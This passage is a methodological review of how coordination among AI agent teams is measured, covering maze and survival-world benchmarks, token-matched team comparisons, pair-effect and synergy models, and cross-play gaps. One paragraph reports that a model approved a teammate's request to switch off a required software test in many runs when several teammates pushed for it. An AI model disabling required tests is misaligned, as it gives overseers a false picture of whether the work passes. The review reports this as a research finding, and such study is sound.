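The score also depended on which agent spoke first. Together, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In a typical opening, o3 defined a coordinate system, fixed the starting point and asked for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1-mini explained the map symbols but not how to name positions. When GPT-4.1-mini went first, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a move or two ahead.

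The researchers tested this further by swapping agents mid-conversation. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models, even though o3 had seen only half of the map and then left. The later o3 joined, the less it helped. A low score can therefore come from a bad start that the pair never recovers from.

In an analysis of 53 pairings, pairs that shared their maps and agreed on the start and goal scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69 between this behaviour and the score. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, against 0.47 for the rest. Stronger models did more of this planning. The analysis controlled for model strength, but it can't show that the planning caused the success.

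A model's score with a copy of itself also isn't a fixed measure of how well it works with others. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with itself but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini spoke first. Its score with itself was low partly because the two copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the grading program couldn't track.

### Separate scores in one world

Another approach is to score individual and joint achievements separately within the same run, as Tessera and colleagues do in ALEM, the simulated survival world described earlier. ALEM has 93 achievements, and 27 of them require or reward coordination. An achievement counts once per run if any agent on the team unlocks it. The base score is the percentage the team earns of the 217 points for ordinary achievements, and the coordination score is the percentage it earns of the 159 points for coordinated ones.

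On the Hard setting, GPT-5.4 teams were about as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro teams at ordinary achievements but far behind on coordination. The much smaller Gemma-4-26B had a base score of 5.9 percent, half of GPT-5.4's, but a coordination score of 9.5 percent, more than twice GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's agents did interact with their teammates, trading about 49 times per run compared with 29 for Gemini's, but they revived fallen teammates half as often.

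Tessera and colleagues also ran a solo baseline with the model Gemma-4-31B, in which a single agent earned 12.8 percent of the base reward. Adding teammates lowered this to 11.4 percent, adding specialised roles lowered it to 10.1 percent, and adding the coordination tasks on Hard lowered it to 7.3 percent. The last two changes also make some actions harder for individuals, such as jobs outside an agent's speciality. So the overall drop shows that the team version is harder, but not how much of the added difficulty comes from coordination.

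The difficulty parameter α should help here, since it changes the coordination demands without changing the map. It worked almost perfectly for agents trained for 100 million steps. Their coordination score fell from 20.0 percent on Easy to 5.6 percent on Hard, while their base score barely changed, from 11.6 to 12.2 percent. For agents trained for a billion steps, however, both scores fell. The language models' average total stayed at about 6 percent on every setting, probably because most of them coordinated too rarely for stricter requirements to affect their scores.

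### Does the coordination score still contain individual skill?

In the game, agents can't mine a diamond together until they have an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, stone, coal, iron, a crafting table and a furnace. Building a shelter takes 10 wood and 5 stone. These requirements may be one reason every language model except Gemini earned at most 2 percent of the reward for joint construction.

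Tessera and colleagues' experiments suggest that the coordination score also measures something other than general ability. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 percent, while its base score fell only from 13.8 to 11.6 percent. Gemma-4-31B's coordination score fell from 8.8 to 3.8 percent, while its base score rose slightly. Communication therefore matters much more for the coordination score than for the base score. Reducing the models' reasoning lowered both scores for both models, as expected if general ability contributes to both.

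Agents also have to divide their time between work that raises the coordination score and work that raises the base score. When Gemma-4-31B received the coordination rules and cues, its coordination score rose sharply, but its base score fell from 10.1 to 7.3 percent. An agent can't collect its own resources while it walks across the map to help with a joint task. So a low coordination score could partly reflect a team's choice to spend its time on other goals.

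Tessera and colleagues also built six teams that mixed different models. They compared each team's score with an expected score, the average that its three models achieved in teams made up only of their own copies. All six mixed teams did worse than expected on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but five of the six did better on base achievements. Coordination also varied with which model played which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 percent with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 percent with Gemini as the miner, against an expected 11.9 percent. The researchers suggest that different models may have trouble aligning how they communicate and plan.

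The same pattern could arise without any such trouble, simply because probabilities multiply. Suppose one strong agent does its part of a task with probability 0.9 and two weaker ones with probability 0.5 each, all independently. If the task needs all three parts, the mixed team succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. Three strong agents would succeed with probability 0.729 and three weak ones with probability 0.125, so the expected average is (0.729 + 0.125 + 0.125)/3, or about 0.33. The mixed team falls well short of that average, although its members work together no worse than those of the uniform teams.

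If only one agent needs to succeed, the comparison reverses. The mixed team succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.975, while the matching teams average about 0.92. Most base achievements are of this kind, since one agent can unlock them for everyone. A comparison with the average therefore can't establish that mixed teams find it harder to communicate, though they may well.

### Holding computation equal

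Studies of reasoning tasks often find that teams beat single agents, but a team of five may also think five times as much. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent and a team under the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates before its final answer, using questions whose answers depend on a chain of facts. The main comparison uses a "sequential" team, which divides each question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next. The paper also tests four other team designs, including a debate in which two agents answer separately and then criticise each other.

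These are the average percentages of correct answers across four models and two sets of questions:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens neither arrangement leaves room for useful reasoning, so that row doesn't show much. From 500 tokens up, one agent does best on average. Debate scores almost as well at the largest budgets, probably because extra thinking no longer helps much, so dividing the tokens does little harm. On the harder set of questions, however, debate between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro often scored highest.

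Tran and Kiela explain the general result with a theorem about information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. Mutual information, written I, is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Since M comes from C alone,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

An agent with C could always write the messages itself and then do whatever the team's last agent would have done with them. The best possible use of C is therefore at least as good as the best possible use of M.

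However, real models don't use their context perfectly, so a team can sometimes help. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 percent of the context with random words, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70 percent the sequential team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences never put the team ahead. The theorem also assumes that one agent could have read everything, so it doesn't apply to tasks that split facts among agents who can't pool them freely.

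A single agent and a team given the same token limit may use different amounts. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed fewer than 300 thinking tokens on average when it worked alone, while the sequential team showed about 500. The single agent was stopping early. A prompt that encouraged it to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score on the harder questions at every budget from 500 tokens up. Matching only the limits would have understated what one agent can do.

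Results outside question answering vary far more. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) standardised tools, prompts and computation across 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. It reports that teams did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial reasoning that divides easily into parts, and 70.0 percent worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. These are the extremes, but they make it hard to defend any general claim that teams help or hurt.

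The study also found that teams help less when the single agent is already good. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) gives the fitted model behind this finding. In standardised units, the effect of adding agents is 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the solo score. This effect reaches zero when P is about 0.17, which corresponds to a solo success rate of about 45 percent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar. In its model, a hierarchy of agents approaches a saturation point, after which more agents or layers add little.

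*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* tests the 45 percent rule on agents that serve users in conversation, with one token count per conversation covering every agent in the system. It also identifies a statistical problem with relating the gain from teamwork to solo ability. The gain is the team score minus the solo score, G = T − S, so any error in measuring S appears in G with the opposite sign. Suppose three models all have a true score of 50, both alone and in a team, but by luck their measured solo scores are 45, 50 and 55. If their measured team scores are all 50, the gains are +5, 0 and −5. Teams would seem to help weak models and hurt strong ones, even though the models are equally able and teamwork has no effect on their true scores. The study includes a lemma for separating this effect of measurement error from a real effect of ability.

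A team can beat a single agent in a fair comparison without coordinating. In one of Tran and Kiela's designs, several agents answer independently and a judge picks the best answer. This team can beat a single attempt because one agent got lucky, even though none of them adapted to the others. To find out whether interaction between agents helped, researchers also need to compare the team with one that uses the same amount of computation but can't communicate.

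### Where subtraction goes wrong

Some tasks have no useful solo baseline. A lone agent scores nothing on ALEM's strictest joint tasks, so subtracting its score would credit the whole team result to coordination, including the part that came from skill. One alternative is to let a single agent control every member of the team and see everything they see, just as the lone maze solver gets both partial maps. Tessera and colleagues used a hand-written program with full access to the game as a reference point. On Hard it scored 17.0 percent on coordination, slightly below Gemini's teams, which had no such access, so the score of such a program shouldn't be mistaken for the best possible score.

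Differences are also hard to compare between strong and weak models. As Khatua and colleagues point out, a drop from 50 to 30 percent and a drop from 80 to 60 are both 20 points, but the first loses 40 percent of the solo score and the second only 25. They therefore also report retention, which is T/S, with both scores averaged over levels of difficulty. The choice matters in practice:

| Model in CooperBench | Solo score | Pair score | Difference | Retention |
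|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.506 | 0.325 | 0.181 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.236 | 0.148 | 0.088 | 0.63 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.374 | 0.171 | 0.203 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.106 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.68 |

GPT-5 loses twice as much as Qwen3-Coder when measured by subtraction, but the two are almost equal when measured by retention. Qwen3-30B looks best on both measures, but this is probably a floor effect because its solo score is so low. MiniMax-M2 looks worst on both, which is firmer evidence of a coordination problem.

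Scores near the maximum also hide differences. Pairs of GPT-5 scored 0.99 on the 6×6 mazes, and Davidson and colleagues traced the failed runs to the grading program. That leaves almost no room to measure a gap between working alone and working together, or to distinguish GPT-5 from newer models. Larger mazes can help. On 8×8 and 10×10 grids, GPT-5 pairs scored only slightly lower, while the other strong models tested did considerably worse. But most models struggle with a split map above 6×6 even when they work alone, so a maze large enough to challenge the best models is too hard to be useful for the rest.

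Khatua and colleagues found the largest gaps on tasks of medium difficulty. Floor and ceiling effects would produce part of this pattern, since a team can't score much lower than a single agent on a task that the single agent almost never completes. They also ranked difficulty by the same solo results they used to calculate the gap, so a task on which the lone agents were lucky looks easier than it is, and its gap looks larger. Using separate runs to rank the tasks would avoid this.

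It's also debatable whether communication should count as coordination. Two agents that each have half of a maze must describe their halves clearly and understand each other's descriptions, which a lone agent with both halves never has to do. An agent may be bad at this whoever its partner is. Khatua and colleagues include communicating in their definition of coordination, so under that definition the effects of poor communication belong in the measurement. Someone who wants to know whether agents can anticipate each other's choices would want to remove those effects. They could test communication without joint decisions by having one copy of a model describe a partial map and another redraw it from the description.

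When a team contains different agents, there is no obvious solo score from which to subtract the team's score. If o3 and GPT-4.1-mini score 0.77 together, the loss from working together depends on whether the baseline is o3's solo score, GPT-4.1-mini's or their average, and none of these baselines shows which agent was responsible. Statistical models that estimate each agent's abilities separately don't require choosing a baseline.

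## Estimating what each agent adds to a team

A single pairing, such as o3 with GPT-4.1-mini, can't show whether a low score comes from one of the agents or from a poor fit between them, but a set of pairings can. The usual approach is to write each score as a sum:

score of i with j = average + effect of i + effect of j + effect of the pair.

An agent's effect is the average score of its teams, across all its partners, minus the overall average. The pair effect is what remains after subtracting the other three terms. Psychologists use a similar breakdown, the Social Relations Model, for pairs of people. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes that model as having actor, partner and relationship components.

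Suppose a developer trains planning agents A, B and C with coding agents X, Y and Z, respectively. The developer then pairs every planning agent with every coding agent and records the percentage of tasks each pair solves.

| | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 80 | 55 | 45 | 60 |
| **B** | 55 | 60 | 35 | 50 |
| **C** | 45 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| **Average** | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

The overall average is 50. A's teams average 60, so A's effect is +10, and X's effect is also +10. Adding these effects to the average gives A and X a predicted score of 50 + 10 + 10 = 70. They score 80, so their pair effect is +10. C and Z have effects of −10 each, so their predicted score is 30. They score 40, so their pair effect is also +10. C and Z fit each other as well as A and X do, although they solve half as many tasks. The six pairs that didn't train together all have pair effects of −5.

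The developer could not have worked this out from the trained pairs alone. Their scores of 80, 60 and 40 could mean that the agents differ in ability and all the pairs fit equally well, or that the agents are equally able and some pairs fit better than others. Rotating the partners lets the developer tell these explanations apart, because A's ability affects all three of A's scores, while A's fit with X affects only one.

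The pair effect also includes luck. If a pair solves about half of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 5 points, which is as large as the negative pair effects in the table. The developer would need many more tasks to detect effects of that size. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) specifies a model for people paired with trained agents, with separate terms for the person's proficiency, the type of agent and the particular trained copy of that agent, since two training runs of one method can produce different teammates. The model has no term for how well a person and an agent suit each other, so any such fit is part of the residual, along with everything else the model doesn't explain.

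Adding a term for every pair of agents does not always improve a model, because each pair needs its own estimate and twenty agents form 190 pairs. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) found the same problem with combinations of five components inside a single agent. Its model with all ten pairwise effects had 16 parameters for 32 observations and fitted noise. The model without pair effects scored better on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters.

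### The pair effect depends on the scale

Rescaling the scores changes the pair effects. Taking logarithms, for example, makes the model compare ratios instead of differences. A and X have the same pair effect as C and Z when measured in points, but when measured in ratios, A and X do 14 percent better than their individual effects predict, while C and Z do 22 percent better.

A pair effect can even disappear on a logarithmic scale if it came only from multiplying probabilities, as in the earlier example of one strong and two weaker agents. Suppose planner A does its part of a task with probability 0.9 and planner B with probability 0.6, while coder X does its part with probability 0.8 and coder Y with probability 0.4. Both parts must succeed, and no agent influences another. The pairs AX, AY, BX and BY then solve 72, 36, 48 and 24 percent of tasks. Measured in percentages, A and X have a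 pair effect of +3 percentage points. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so all four pair effects become zero.

The logarithm of the success rate isn't always the right scale, however. If the team succeeds whenever any one agent does, the failure probabilities of independent agents multiply, so their contributions add on a scale of log failure rates. Choosing a scale therefore means assuming how the agents' efforts would combine without coordination.

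In the table of nine pairs, A does better than B with X, but B does better than A with Y. If individual effects added up on some scale, A would have the same lead over B on that scale with every partner. No rescaling that keeps the scores in order can remove the reversal. A reversal like this is therefore much better evidence of a real pair effect than a leftover of a few points, provided it is too large to be luck.

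### Sharing out the result

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, takes a different approach. It divides a team's result among its members. Let v(C) be the score of team C, and let n be the number of agents. Agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum covers every team C that doesn't include i. In other words, if the agents join one at a time in a random order, φᵢ is the average amount by which the score rises when i joins.

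Suppose two agents earn 100 together and nothing alone. If agent 1 joins first, it adds 0 and agent 2 then adds 100. If agent 2 joins first, the amounts are reversed. Each agent adds 50 on average across the two orders.

The Shapley value divides the joint gain of 100 without showing how much of it came from coordination. In one task, each agent might hold half of a password and enter it at any time during the day. In another, the two might have to carry a sheet of glass down a staircase. In both tasks, a lone agent scores 0 and a successful pair scores 100, so each agent's share is 50, even though carrying the glass takes a lot of coordination and entering the password takes almost none.

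The same problem arises when a team gains without any interaction between its members. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) selected teams of three language models whose answers a program combined. Across seven benchmarks, teams chosen only for their members' accuracy answered 74.72 percent of questions correctly, while teams chosen partly because their members made different mistakes answered 75.52 percent. The Shapley value would divide this small gain among the models just as it would a gain from coordination.

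*A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions* (Rahwan, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2014) lists four properties that together are unique to the Shapley value. Interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never changes a team's score gets nothing, the shares add up to the whole result, and an agent's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each. These are sensible rules for dividing a reward, but none concerns why the team succeeded. Calculating the Shapley value also requires a score for every possible team, and ten agents can form 1,023 teams, counting agents working alone.

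### Synergy as a departure from the norm

Rahwan and colleagues wanted to measure the team as a whole rather than divide its result among its members. They object to measuring synergy by subtracting members' solo scores from the team's score, because some people do very well alone but badly in every group. Subtraction would give any group with such a person a poor synergy score, even though no particular group is at fault.

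Rahwan and colleagues therefore compare a team with what its members usually contribute. They calculate an agent's Shapley value in every team that includes it, and average the results to get the agent's typical impact, φ̄ᵢ. The synergy of team C is then

χ(C) = v(C) − Σ φ̄ᵢ,

where the sum covers the members of C. In the password task, each agent's Shapley value is 0 when it works alone and 50 in the pair, so its typical impact is 25. The pair's synergy is 100 − 25 − 25 = 50, and each agent working alone has a synergy of −25. When the whole pool has just two agents, the pair's synergy is always half of v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}), so it adds nothing to simple subtraction.

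The two methods can disagree once there are three agents. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each contribute 20 wherever they work, while agent 3 contributes 60 alone but only 20 in any team.

| Team | Score | Score minus solo scores | Synergy χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 20 | 0 | +6.7 |
| 3 alone | 60 | 0 | +16.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 40 | 0 | +13.3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 40 | −40 | −16.7 |
| All three | 60 | −40 | −10.0 |

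Subtraction gives every team with agent 3 a score of −40. The synergy measure gives these teams milder scores, because it treats much of the shortfall as typical of agent 3. But it also lets a pair's synergy depend on an agent outside the pair. Agents 1 and 2 get a synergy of +13.3, although together they earn exactly the sum of their solo scores. Their losses with agent 3 lower their typical impact, so an ordinary result scores above what is typical for them.

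Rahwan and colleagues prove that theirs is the only measure with these five properties:

- Replacing an agent with an interchangeable one leaves the synergy unchanged.
- Adding an agent that never affects any score leaves the synergy unchanged.
- Subtracting each team's synergy from its score leaves a plain sum of individual contributions.
- The synergies of all possible teams add up to zero.
- If two sets of scores are added together, so are the synergies.

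The zero-sum property makes the average team the baseline, though another baseline could reasonably have been chosen. The researchers admit that the last property is "not very intuitive". They prove a second theorem that replaces both that property and the rule about interchangeable agents with the condition that a team's synergy must stay the same if what its members add to every possible team stays the same.

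Whether a team shows positive or negative synergy can depend on the choice of norm. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of four language models on several benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the members averaged 67.3 percent alone, and the teams scored 76 and 83 percent in two versions of the experiment. But at least one member was right when working alone on 88.8 percent of the questions. The teams therefore had positive synergy compared with their average member, but negative synergy compared with choosing a correct answer whenever any member had one.

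### Giving each person two abilities

So far, each agent has had one effect, which mixes its skill at the task with its skill at working with others. Item response models can separate the two. These models come from educational testing, and they estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In the simplest version, a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

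P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The probability is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and 73 percent when ability is one unit higher. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies such models to AI, treating each language model under each test condition as a separate test-taker. It finds evidence of two distinct planning abilities.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) gives each person one ability for working alone, θ, and another for working with AI, κ. A question has difficulty β for a person working alone and β + γ for a person working with AI, so γ is negative when AI makes the question easier. The probability of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty, which is θ − β alone and κ − (β + γ) with AI. If a question has β = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, a person with θ = 0 and κ = 1 has a 38 percent chance of answering it correctly alone and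 a 73 percent chance with AI. Someone with the same θ but a κ of 0 would have only a 50 percent chance with AI.

The data came from 667 people who gave 11,008 answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered three questions alone, and some then answered three more alone. Everyone finished with nine questions during which they could chat with a randomly assigned AI, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People working alone were right 55.5 percent of the time. After adjusting for differences among people and questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

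The two-ability model predicted answers left out of the fitting better than a simpler model that gave each person a single ability. The difference was 50.9 units of log predictive density, with a standard error of 10.2, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 (95 percent interval 0.15 to 0.54), so people who did well alone tended to do better with AI too, but their ranking changed a lot. But this estimate uses only three solo questions per person. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). There is strong evidence that the two abilities are separate, though it is much less certain how separate they are.

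κ is also not purely a measure of coordination. A person can do well with AI by copying its correct answers. When Riedl and Weidmann controlled for how often the AI answered each question correctly by itself, the spread in people's collaborative ability fell by 27 percent. So the AI's own knowledge explains part of it, but not most of it. People also improved on questions that the AI usually got wrong alone.

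Subtracting θ from κ to get each person's boost from AI would not give a cleaner measure of collaborative skill. The boost correlated at about −0.89 with solo ability, since people who do badly alone have more room to improve, so someone with a large boost may just be weak at mathematics.

As a negative control, the researchers applied their method to an earlier experiment that involved nothing like a conversation, so the method should not find the same kind of gain. In that experiment, 1,621 people gave 65,840 answers about the tone of book and beer reviews and about logical reasoning problems from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI's fixed answer with its confidence and sometimes an explanation.

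| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Change where AI was right | Change where AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Logical reasoning | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

People with AI beat both people alone and AI alone on all three tasks, but the AI helped them only where it was right. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people with AI did worse than people without it. The method therefore doesn't automatically show gains on questions the AI can't answer.

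This check supports the finding about gains on hard questions, but it doesn't test the separation of θ from κ. Each person in the earlier experiment worked either alone or with AI, never both, so nobody could estimate two abilities for the same person. The two experiments also used different tasks and kinds of AI, so comparing them can't show that conversation caused the difference in results.

### Applying the model to AI agents

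Riedl and Weidmann's study measures people working with AI. It doesn't measure how well AI agents work with each other. To use the same model for that, researchers would need every agent to answer the same bank of questions alone and with several partners. They would also need to rotate those partners, which the study did not do, since each person used only one AI model. Riedl and Weidmann give the formula for a rotated design, in which the ability of a pair is

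κᵢ + κₘ + δᵢₘ.

Here κᵢ and κₘ are the collaborative abilities of the two partners, and δᵢₘ is their compatibility. This is the additive model from the start of this section, moved to the scale of item response models. They note that their data can't identify δ. For AI agents, researchers would have to estimate δ from repeated runs of every pairing. They should probably keep pairs of identical copies separate, because copies share habits that would look like compatibility.

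*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) collects some of the data needed to estimate what each agent adds. It tests language models alone with all the information, paired with copies of themselves, and paired with different models. The lone model can also revise its answer once, which makes up for the extra passes a pair gets through conversation.

Having too few agents may be harder to fix than having too little data. Riedl and Weidmann could estimate a correlation because they had hundreds of people. With 19 language models, a measured correlation of 0.34 would have a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.69, even if each model's two abilities were known exactly. Models from the same company also resemble each other, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

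A design that takes less compute keeps the teammates the same and changes only the agent under test. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test 19 models on 240 tasks. In each task, one teammate follows a script that creates a problem, such as withholding a fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. A model's score counts only the tasks it can solve alone with full information. Models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points in their scores as teammates.

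This is useful for comparing models in one setting, but it can't separate an agent's own effect from its fit with these particular teammates. Similarly, in the table of planners and coders, testing A, B and C only with Y would put B first. Some of the tasks also measure qualities other than coordination, such as willingness to report misconduct.

### Is collaborative ability a stable trait?

Research on human teams offers a way to test whether an individual's contribution is stable. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) randomly assigned people to several teams and predicted each team's result from its members' solo skills. They measured a person's contribution as the average of actual minus predicted results across that person's teams. Because assignment was random, differences between the person's teammates should average out over enough teams. Some people's teams consistently beat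 the prediction.

The method needs many teams. If a player with an even chance of winning each game wins three out of four, the player's average is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, which could easily be luck. Even after 25 games, the standard error is about 0.1, or ten percentage points of winning probability. Elbert, Kosse and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Team Success?*, used 25 games as the minimum when they applied the method to 1.6 million team matches in an online strategy game. They estimated players' contributions from one half of the matches and tested them on the other half, which tests stability better than fitting all the matches at once. The residual can still include skills that solo play doesn't reveal, such as playing a supporting role well.

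The best evidence that people's ability to collaborate with AI is stable across tasks comes from Riedl and Weidmann, who estimated it separately on questions the AI could solve alone and questions it couldn't. The two estimates correlated at 0.80, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.96. But each person answered questions from only one subject, so the study can't show whether someone who works well with AI on physics also works well with it on moral reasoning.

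Among AI agents, the evidence is less favourable. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, Grok 4.7 scored 45 percent at handling conflict and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8 percent, but at sharing and seeking information, Grok scored 24 percent and Opus 92. Rescaling the scores cannot remove this kind of reversal. It probably isn't noise, since two runs of the same tasks agreed, but it depends partly on what counts as success. Models earn a higher conflict score for holding firm, yet those that gave in still secured deals worth about as much to the team as those that held firm without fully succeeding.

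Changing an agent's teammates can also change its behaviour, and the effect can be much larger for one model than for another. Wu and colleagues tested whether models would approve a teammate's request to switch off a required software test. Opus 5.5 approved in 22 percent of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48 percent when four or more teammates backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates, it approved in only 8 percent. GPT-6 Astra never approved in any of these tests. In the mazes described in the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4 also scored far higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with a copy of itself.

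Riedl and Weidmann's negative control suggests one reason a score might not carry over to a new partner. People differed in how much they deferred to the AI, and on two of the three tasks these differences were nearly as large as the differences in their judgment. A person who always copies the AI would get 84 percent on the reviews and 65 percent on the logic problems. This habit would be stable, but the score would depend entirely on the partner's accuracy.

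*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) builds this dependence into its definition of social intelligence, which is expected performance over a chosen set of environments and other agents, with a weight for each. Changing the set or the weights can reverse a ranking. With equal weights, planner A averages 60 and planner B 50. If 80 percent of their future partners resemble Y, and the rest are split evenly between X and Z, A averages 56.5 and B 57.

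## Testing agents with partners they have not met

In the table of planners and coders, the three pairs that had trained together averaged 60 percent, while the other six averaged 45 percent. Researchers often set up this comparison deliberately by training several teams separately and then swapping members between them. They treat the drop in score as a sign of how the agents would do with strangers. The drop is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because different problems can cause it and its size depends on which strangers the researchers choose.

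### Self-play and cross-play scores

Suppose one training run produces the joint policy π, with π₁ for the first role and π₂ for the second, and another run produces π′. The self-play score of π is J(π₁, π₂), the expected total reward when its two halves play together. The cross-play score of the two runs is

XP(π, π′) = ½ [ J(π₁, π′₂) + J(π′₁, π₂) ].

The formula averages over both role assignments because an agent can be good in one role and bad in the other. In the maze study, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, so their cross-play score is about 0.70. For a team of n agents, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) takes joint policies from n runs and averages over every way of giving each run one role.

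A cross-play matrix shows the scores for all the pairings. Row i, column j holds the score when run i supplies the first agent and run j supplies the second. Here is a matrix for the game Cat and Dog, in which Alice can use a lamp to tell Bob which pet she sees. Runs 1 and 2 have learned that "on" means cat, and run 3 has learned that it means dog.

| | Bob from run 1 | Bob from run 2 | Bob from run 3 |
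|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice from run 1** | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| **Alice from run 2** | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| **Alice from run 3** | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The average self-play score, the mean of the diagonal, is 10. The average cross-play score, the mean of the other six cells, is (2 × 10 − 4 × 10)/6, or about −3.3, so the gap is 13.3. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual interpretation, which is that a small gap means agents coordinate as well with strangers as with familiar partners, and a large gap means they rely on arbitrary conventions.

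Unlike the gap, the matrix shows two groups that work perfectly among themselves and fail completely with each other. An average of −3.3 doesn't reveal this. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster, so a handful of runs may miss a whole group. Filling in more cells doesn't make up for having few runs. Ten runs give 90 cells off the diagonal, but each run appears in 18 of them, so one bad run can lower all 18. To calculate margins of error, Wolski and colleagues therefore use each run in only one pairing per version of the training program.

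### Why a gap opens

Gessler and colleagues say a gap can come from poor training, failure in unfamiliar situations, or incompatible conventions. They regard only the last as a true coordination problem.

Uneven training can lower cross-play scores more than self-play scores, even when no agent follows any convention. Suppose a task succeeds only if both agents do their part. Five of ten training runs produce agents that always do their part, and the other five produce agents that do it half of the time. Average self-play success is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.25)/10, or 62.5 percent, while average cross-play success is 55.6 percent, a gap of about 7 points. In this simple model, the gap is exactly the sample variance of the agents' success probabilities, so uneven training always produces a gap. One precaution is to discard failed training runs before comparing scores, as Wolski and colleagues did with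 11 of their 22 versions.

The Button Game, described earlier, isolates failure in unfamiliar situations, because the bulbs always reveal the pet but each Bob knows only the bulbs used by the Alice he trained with. Suppose there are ten buttons and each Alice settles on one at random during training. A Bob paired with a new Alice recognises her bulbs one time in ten and scores 10. Otherwise he has never seen them, and if he guesses blindly he scores 0 on average. The average score is then 1 in cross-play and 10 in self-play, a gap of 9.

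In Cat and Dog, lamp codes chosen at random give an average cross-play score of 0 and a gap of 10. Practice with every bulb would close the gap in the Button Game, which looks almost the same. But in Cat and Dog, a Bob who has practised both codes still can't tell which one a new Alice is using.

### Ten cooks in each kitchen

Gessler and colleagues used this difference to examine Overcooked, a popular benchmark in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes in a small kitchen. Both cooks see everything, so neither has information the other lacks. Agents trained through self-play still did badly with new partners in some kitchens.

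The researchers trained ten agents per kitchen in ordinary self-play and ten more with added starting states. For the second group, they let the agents play with each other, saved every tenth state, and started later self-play games from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated this ten times during training. These agents practised in situations that strangers create, such as plates left on unusual counters, without training with a stranger.

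| Kitchen | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, added states | Cross-play, ordinary | Cross-play, added states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 | 59 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, nearly the whole gap between self-play and cross-play scores came from unfamiliar situations. Reporting the gap alone is risky. In Coordination Ring, cross-play rose by 102 points, but the gap fell by only 47 because self-play also rose, from 214 to 269.

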